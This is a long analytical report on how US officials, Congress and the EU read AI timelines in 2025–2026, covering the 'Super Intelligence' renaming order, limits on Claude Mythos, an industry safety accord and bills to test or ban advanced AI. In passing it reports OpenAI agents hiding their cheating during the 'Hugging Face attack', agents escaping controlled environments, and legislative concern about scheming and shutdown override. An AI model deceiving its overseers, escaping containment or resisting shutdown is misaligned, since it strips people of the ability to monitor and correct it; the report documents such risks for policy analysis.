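Both men's views matched the industry's at the time. In January Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August he was saying the term was not useful. An official who based his expectations on what AI executives said would have raised them in winter and lowered them in summer, regardless of what the models could do.

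### Testing the inference

Sacks's evidence counts against the story in which a single company pulls away from everyone else. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since five companies could reach it within months of each other. Events had not yet disproved the story either, because a self-improving model needs to be able to do AI research largely by itself, and nobody claimed that any model of August 2025 could. *AI 2027*, the scenario Vance had read, was set two years later. Krishnan's claim was stronger and had less evidence behind it, because one disappointing product cannot prove that AGI won't arrive within several years.

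*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that reviewers made the wrong comparison when judging whether GPT-5 showed that progress had slowed. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people compared it with much older technology, but they compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old and with OpenAI's own intermediate releases, one of which the company could easily have named GPT-5.

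METR's measure allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the length of software task that each model finished about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimates are the ones Obsolete cited that August, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Released | Task length | Months since previous model | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
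| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 29 | 6.1 months |

The jump to GPT-5 was about 27-fold, slightly smaller than the 33-fold jump to GPT-4, but it took five months less. The pace was slightly faster than for GPT-4 and than METR's average since 2019 of one doubling about every seven months. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading tests, and GPT-5 scored 69.

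Some tests showed smaller gains, but their scores had little room left to rise. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 93.4 per cent. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain of 67 points because only 33 remained. But on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test built from real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had solved 2.8 per cent, and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent.

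The sceptics had better arguments than pointing to GPT-5. Obsolete itself mentions a METR experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought they were working faster, and another in which code that passed automatic tests still needed a lot of repair. Good scores on well-defined tasks can therefore overstate how useful a model is at work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a survey published in March 2025, five months before GPT-5, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

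METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 were far ahead of GPT-5's, which is evidence against the idea that progress had stalled. Sacks's point about competition has held up better, since OpenAI followed Anthropic's model with Astra within months. Krishnan's "proven wrong" now looks premature, though neither development settles when AGI will come.

Sacks still held his position in November 2025, when he blamed AI's unpopularity on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. That spring, after Mythos, other officials began to discuss government review of new models before release. They were concerned about Mythos's skill at hacking, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*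 treats the discussions as an admission that the earlier fears were justified. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### The Action Plan and the chips

Most of the policy that fits Sacks's outlook came before his post. The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, fifteen days before GPT-5's release, so disappointment with that model cannot explain the plan. It called for faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to friendly countries, and government tests of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

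It is ambiguous evidence of what officials believed. Data centres are worth building even if AI is only a very valuable product, though the belief that AGI is close would be a reason to build them faster. The tests look like a precaution, and they were assigned to the former AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June while complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. Officials could support all of these measures without predicting when AGI would arrive. The AI Now Institute argues that Biden and Trump both used the government to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI, which would mean that what their advisers said differed mostly in tone.

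A think-tank researcher quoted by the Financial Times, and in turn by Obsolete, called the effort to spread American AI abroad a significant departure and said the likely reason was "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off scenario". If a government expected years of ordinary competition instead of a sudden leap to superintelligence, it would want customers for its AI more than it would want to keep the technology close.

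The same choice arose over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training models but very good at running them. The administration had blocked its sale, then reversed the decision. Obsolete places the reversal shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July that Washington would grant the licences. Lutnick explained the reversal at the time by saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Sacks also vocally supported looser controls.

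Amodei had argued in January for banning the H20. He thought that AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips and might be only a year or two away, so the number of chips China had by then could decide whether one country or two had such AI. If AGI is fifteen years away, a lead in chips in 2027 matters much less, and the market share Lutnick wanted matters more. The Financial Times reported in August that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek had tried, failed and gone back to Nvidia. That supported both Lutnick's belief that Chinese developers still needed American chips and Amodei's belief that they would struggle without them.

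## The Trump administration in 2026: "Super Intelligence" as the official name

Trump's officials, who had argued in 2025 about which American chips China could buy, were also arguing by the spring of 2026 about which American companies could use a new American model. By the end of the year the administration had widened government testing of new models, signed a safety accord with six companies and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The order that introduced the new name contains no claim that machines far beyond human ability have arrived or soon will, although the name suggests that belief to anyone who follows AI research.

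### Limits on Mythos

Anthropic at first gave about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. When it wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House objected, Platformer reported that spring. Officials thought the model was so good at exploiting flaws in software that wider access would endanger national security. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the companies and its government users, which Anthropic denied.

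The government's position was confused. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and some officials were helping other agencies get the model. Other officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months because the company had refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its technology. The administration had tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk over that refusal and was defending the label in court.

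The New York Times, as quoted in Platformer, reported that officials were discussing a working group of executives and civil servants to consider how the government should oversee new models. One option was a formal review before release, perhaps like the one Britain was developing, in which several government bodies would check models against safety standards. Biden had required companies to test their models and share the results before release, and Trump had ended that requirement in his first week. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI now agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done under Biden. Some critics feared that the administration would use its new influence to hold back models whose answers it considered "woke".

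In June, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its purpose section credits light regulation with keeping America ahead, but says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order provided for classified tests of AI models, government access to new models before anyone else, and a government search for software bugs. It also created several working groups on AI and computer security, though heise found a major gap in its coverage of the security of AI systems themselves. The same month, US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models.

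The limits on Mythos and the plans to review its successors were a large change of policy for an administration that had mocked such ideas a year earlier. Its beliefs changed less, since these measures were a response to hacking.

### The order of 29 September

Trump announced the new name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said American documents "and hopefully the world's" would adopt it, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also claimed that the United States had a large lead over China, rejected global control of AI and told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whom Stan cites, thought the real message was that Trump did not want anyone to regulate the technology. The next day Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the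 name at the UN Security Council, where he argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation.

Trump made the change formal a week later, on 29 September. That morning he launched America.gov, a website where people can ask models made by Google and xAI about government services. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He then gave a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives, and that evening he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text.

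Agencies have to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The policy section also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever an existing federal statute already counts as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a legal analysis, summarizes the statute as covering any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include systems the United States has had for decades, such as bank fraud filters and film recommendation software.

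The purpose section of the order is more ambitious. It says that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that, as they improve, they "increasingly represent" a new era. The claim is about existing products and where they are heading, and it sets no level of ability for machines to reach and gives no year. The closest thing to a forecast is the phrase "as these capabilities continue to improve", which assumes further progress. Biden's memorandum had been a little more cautious.

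The White House's fact sheet is no more specific. It says the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", according to MeriTalk. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* adds that officials wanted to recognise the "immense opportunity" of a technology that keeps advancing.

The purpose section describes extraordinary capabilities, while the definition also covers systems as ordinary as a fraud filter. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition that would reflect the capabilities in the purpose section, and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Mondaq points out that agencies rely on the present definition in contract terms, reporting duties and grant programmes, and that states might keep it even if the federal government adopted a new one. A narrower definition would also require the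 government to decide what a machine must be able to do to count as Super Intelligence, a question that both the Biden and Trump administrations had avoided.

Kratsios had to send his proposal to the president by 28 November but did not have to publish it. No text seems to have become public by early December.

### A name for everything

Trump had a political reason for the change. In introducing the order, Hindustan Times cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. After November's midterm elections, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, described the renaming as an attempt to rehabilitate a technology that voters had just shown was unpopular. Trump himself also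 objected to the technology's image, complaining that "artificial" sounds fake.

Federal agencies have since used the name for ordinary policies and programs. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a new White House website, applies it to two orders that Trump signed in July 2025, when the government still called the technology AI. One sped up permits for data centres and the other promoted exports of American technology, which the site now calls "the American SI Stack". The site also advertises a "Presidential SI Challenge" for schoolchildren.

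The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes its founding memorandum. The task force will coordinate investigations, recommend priorities for prosecutors and pursue foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters who misuse "SI". It has also absorbed a group that was set up in January to challenge state AI laws and still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The same day, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges over a large fraud that had allegedly used generative AI, a kind of case they need to deal with whether or not AGI ever arrives.

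Even the president's allies have been slow to adopt the new term. The Washington Post found that only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians since the order used it, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (2026). By contrast, nearly all of Trump's allies had taken up "Gulf of America". Kash Patel, the FBI director, used both the old and new terms for AI in one post. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, replied "We call it SI around here, remember?" when a reporter asked him whether AI had caused a nationwide halt to flights.

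Trump has answered with threats. According to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, he wrote in October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day Kratsios's definition was due, he attacked a Fox News host for saying "artificial" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission could pressure companies by issuing guidance or questioning their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

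### The accord and the Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026), a Czech news article, the companies agreed to put strong internal controls on their models' capabilities, create teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance spoke on the day of the signing in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating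 them.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes his career as a corporate lawyer and then as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Clayton had led the intelligence agencies for two months and had no background in AI research. One of his three deputies is Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon. Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser by the spring, takes part from outside government.

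Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises details of the group's charter that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The group will examine how companies now report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government, and suggest ways to improve the federal response under existing legal powers. It will leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risk. Trump can extend the group's work or pass it to an agency.

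On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates. The table shows them alongside the deadlines for the legal definition and for Clayton's report. The deadline for Clayton's report is counted from the day Trump announced the Force.

| Step | Who has to take it | Due |
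|---|---|---|
| Propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" | Kratsios | 28 November 2026 |
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | The six companies | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for controls that stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways | The six companies | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | The six companies | 31 January 2027 |
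| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The six companies | 31 January 2027 (a target) |
| Report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal role | Super Intelligence Force | About 1 February 2027 |

At the meeting, officials also repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

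### Whether the word shows the expectation

If "AI" replaced "Super Intelligence" in these documents, the companies would need the same audits by the same dates, and Clayton would write the same report. Only the renaming order would lose its purpose. The name is therefore almost no evidence of what officials expect, which has to be judged from their other remarks and their policies.

Trump came closest to a forecast when he announced the Force. He said that, by many accounts, AI would affect human development more than the Industrial Revolution had. An effect that large would make it transformative AI, so the remark goes well beyond anything in the order. But he credited the opinion to others, as Senator Blumenthal had, and he gave no date, so someone could agree with him and still expect the change to take half a century.

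According to the government's website, America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. But if the term covers every fraud filter, dozens of countries already have Super Intelligence and there is nothing left to race for. Trump's line at the UN about winning has the same problem. Either the speakers mean something nobody has built yet, which would be close to what AI researchers mean by superintelligence, or they mean a lasting lead in an existing industry. The website's wording fits the second reading better, since it promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", and an ecosystem is made up of customers and suppliers.

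Clayton's remarks to the Wall Street Journal fit both readings. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, and he argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. This sounds as if he expected a breakthrough. But *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times on the same interview, quotes him describing the president's aim as making sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", which implies that it already exists. Clayton was probably using the president's new word for AI in general, and he didn't suggest in either remark when anything would happen.

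The controls on models are better evidence that officials were worried, but the worry was about existing AI. The accord's clause on models entering computer systems in unexpected ways closely matches the Hugging Face attack, so an official would want it even if they thought AI would never improve again.

Trump refused to regulate AI, but he could still have believed that superintelligence was coming. A president who thought a decisive technology was two years away, with China close behind, might refuse to slow down for that reason. In 2025, Vance had reasoned in much the same way about a pause.

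The pace of the administration's own work is stronger evidence that it does not expect AGI soon. If Trump's advisers expected machines to surpass people before his term ends in January 2029, a four-month study confined to existing legal powers would be a slow start, and leaving most of the risk to the companies would be odd. According to Ben Buchanan, Biden's team did not expect AGI during its own term, and nothing in the 2026 orders suggests that Trump's team expects it during his.

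Bessent, at least, did not seem to be preparing for superintelligence. In an interview that Axios published on 3 October, he dismissed AI leaders' warnings of an existential threat as alarmist and unhelpful. He wanted the laboratories to police themselves and find solutions, and he believed they had come to accept that responsibility.

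## Members of the US Congress

Bessent wanted the laboratories to regulate themselves, but some legislators in both parties wanted the government to regulate them. In September 2025 a Republican and a Democrat introduced a Senate bill that would require companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and a House Democrat proposed banning superintelligence and imprisoning people who built it. Neither bill has progressed in committee.

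### A bill to test models

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had outlined a licensing system for high-risk AI before the 2024 hearing at which Blumenthal repeated "the latest prediction". On 29 September 2025 they introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It begins by saying that the country must set up a testing programme "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The clause gives no date and names no expert, but it treats AGI as where the technology is heading, which Biden's memorandum had avoided doing.

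The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. A high-end AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need nearly four months at full speed to reach that total. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. Needing that approval could become a problem as training methods improve. Amodei estimated that training costs fall fourfold each year. If that fall came entirely from needing fewer operations, a company could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the bill wouldn't cover the new model.

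Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over their code, their training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns during training, if the secretary asked. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test, because the bill sets no pass mark and its sponsors left any power to refuse permission to a later law.

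The programme would have to open within 90 days. Its staff would run classified tests, attack the models as a skilled enemy would, and give each company a report on the risks they found. They would be looking for signs of several kinds of "adverse AI incident":

- loss of human control
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
- threats to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it
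- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

The definition of loss of control is very wide, including any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. It predates the Hugging Face attack by ten months and describes it well, but it also covers a customer-service chatbot that starts giving medical advice.

The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by an ability to get around human control. It would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". One option the bill names is nationalisation, a striking thing for a Republican senator to propose even studying. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licences,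 certification, monitoring of AI hardware and possibly a new agency. The programme would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's tests would be useful even if superintelligence never came, because they would tell the government which models could help a terrorist or attack a power grid. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Hawley introduced it, the plan for permanent oversight would have been due on 24 September 2026. Instead, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, showed no further action by June 2026. Parts of the bill may survive in a long draft bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which has sections with the same titles on the evaluation programme and the duty to take part in it.

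### Left and right

The Hugging Face attack gave members an event to respond to, rather than a forecast. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Lieu's website. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take emergency action. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

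That month Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, briefed members behind closed doors at the Capitol. He thought Congress had perhaps a year, and little longer, to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He also described how other people's estimates of the time until superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, until "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years".

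Sanders, an independent from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, came to the subject through his concern about jobs and the power of large companies. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet "in the not-so-distant future". He said Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people.

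In March 2026 Sanders proposed a bill to halt data centre construction. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's official summary, justifies the halt largely with forecasts by AI executives and other very rich men. It quotes Elon Musk, "the wealthiest person alive", whose fortune it puts at $826.6 billion, as saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs. It also quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Sanders treats such remarks as admissions, which is reasonable when an executive is describing a danger. But companies would also like their investors to believe that AI will do every job, so Sanders, though hostile to the industry, was repeating some of its most flattering forecasts.

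Republicans' reasons varied more. Hawley's bill addressed foreign adversaries and terrorists as well as jobs and civil liberties, while Moran's was a response to a computer break-in. Blackburn's draft combined the testing programme with a council on children's online safety and restrictions on AI companions for minors, which suggests that worry about children drew some conservatives towards regulating the biggest models too. Outside Congress, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also opposed data centres, as Sanders did, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and both men attended a conference on AI that September.

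Both sides distrusted the AI companies, but members who shared that distrust disagreed about what to do. JD Vance, who also distrusted them, concluded in 2024 that new rules would mostly protect the biggest firms, while Sanders concluded that the government should be able to close those firms down.

### The ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Most of its other provisions deal with AI that has not reached that level.

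The first of these is a freeze on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and 10,000 chips running at full capacity would reach it in about twelve days. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the freeze would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The freeze therefore has no fixed length, and a president could prolong it by nominating nobody to run the department or shorten it by quickly hiring staff who favoured lenient rules.

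After the freeze, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The government could refuse approval, which it could not do under the 2025 bill.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. He said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement in particular. Taken literally, the clause on deception could outlaw models that companies already have, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack. The official summary may be less strict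 than Casar's description, since according to Stan it lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. Its staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The last duty assumes that officials could destroy a superintelligence, although the sponsors want the ban because people might be unable to control one.

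People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The United States would seek treaties against superintelligence and use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

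Casar said that in four years AI had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to models nobody could properly control, while remaining "less regulated than the average food truck". In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office argued that the bill would hold companies to what they had already said. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and the office said none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. OpenAI had, however, paused part of its training for two weeks in August.

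The ban and the freeze need different justifications. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a permanent ban on it would do very little harm for decades, because nobody could have built it. The freeze would do companies and their customers a great deal of harm from the first day. To defend the freeze, the sponsors need to show either that superintelligence is close or that present models are too dangerous to improve without new rules. They argued both, and the Hugging Face attack gave them better evidence for the second.

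### The opponents' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. This only partly answers Castro, who was talking about better models than those doctors have now. Doctors could keep using their current models, but the freeze would stop companies from developing the most advanced of the better ones.

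Other critics asked what would happen abroad. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that companies in other countries could continue work that was illegal in the United States. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. In an interview for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had been sensible enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports the bill less than he suggested, because Reagan's treaty bound both countries, while the bill would freeze American development immediately and seek foreign agreements afterwards.

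During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for something more modest, an agreement with China "on basic inspections and safety standards". He said the American people were deeply concerned about AI.

Enforcement would be hard even within the United States. Computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across many tasks had gone too far, as TechRadar notes. That is harder than counting computational operations, and a mistake could send someone to prison.

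People who take the danger seriously also disagreed about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said in a personal capacity that the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. From the left, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the bill's premise. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. She thought the danger came from the people who controlled the technology.

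### After the midterms

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded that action "can't wait until 2027". She wanted Congress to make pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence a top priority, and she asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted. Her deadline for legislation was unrealistic, because the Democrats had won both chambers earlier that November but would not control either until January 2027.

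On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Sanders warned about what would follow if AI became smarter than human beings, "which most scientists believe could happen in the very near future" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

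This sentence is the closest the speech comes to a forecast, and it goes further than the evidence. Many researchers might agree with it because it says only "could". But even the earlier of the two central dates in the latest AI Impacts survey was 2042. Hinton had told members that "a lot of" researchers expected superintelligence within a few years. In Sanders's speech this became "most scientists", much as Toner's "some" had become "the latest prediction" in 2024.

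Sanders told senators that he was no expert and asked them to listen to people who were. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists the people he quoted. Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within a few decades. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said that "we're playing with fire". Amodei said that AI systems were unpredictable and difficult to control, and Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control of AI in ten years. Only Musk's warning includes anything like a date for machines overtaking people, and ten years is arguably too long to count as "very near".

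Sanders conceded that his critics might be right and that AI might develop safely without new laws. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said. This is again the argument for insurance, and it would still hold if AGI did not arrive by the predicted date.

The table sets out what members said or wrote, with the date they gave, if any, and the people they relied on.

| Member | Occasion | Date for AGI or superintelligence | Authority | Main worries |
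|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Their bill, September 2025 | None | Nobody named | Loss of control, foreign adversaries, jobs, competition between companies |
| Greg Casar (Democrat) | Announcing and introducing the ban, September 2026 | None | Unnamed experts | Loss of control, weapons |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Statement during Xi's visit, September 2026 | None | Public concern | Lack of an agreement with China |
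| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | Reply to Wang, November 2026 | None, but Congress should act before 2027 | Engineers and scientists at AI companies | Catastrophe if Congress does nothing |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | Senate speech, December 2026 | "The very near future" | Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Musk | Loss of control, jobs, company power, democracy |

Sanders also claimed support from voters. He cited a poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and November votes that approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict them. He called the result "an unmistakable message". The votes showed clear opposition to data centres, but people can oppose one because of its effect on the local environment without having any opinion on superintelligence. A Politico poll is more relevant. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026)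 reports that about two in three Americans in that poll saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, though people who see that risk do not necessarily support a freeze.

The ban also went to the Senate Commerce Committee, in September, and had not advanced by the day of the speech. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then decide which bills get a vote. Sanders is expected to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs, but his bill would probably go to the Commerce Committee again. If both chambers passed it, it would go to Trump, who told the UN in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

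## The European Commission President's claim about human reasoning

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said the European Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. She is president of the Commission, which proposes EU laws and budgets and enforces the EU's rules for AI companies. Six months later, scientists asked her to retract the forecast. The dispute featured Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, two of the four people Bernie Sanders later quoted in his December 2026 speech.

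### An example in a speech about money

The forecast takes up two sentences of von der Leyen's *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025, SPEECH/25/1284). The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. The budget then in force dated from 2019 and 2020, and von der Leyen said that 90 per cent of the money was committed from the start and less than 4 per cent was flexible. The EU had since faced a pandemic, a war in Ukraine, floods and an earthquake, and she wanted the next budget to leave more room for unexpected events.

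AI was her first example of a surprise. She said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around ...", but the Commission now expected this "to happen already next year". She added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, then talked about storms and heatwaves.

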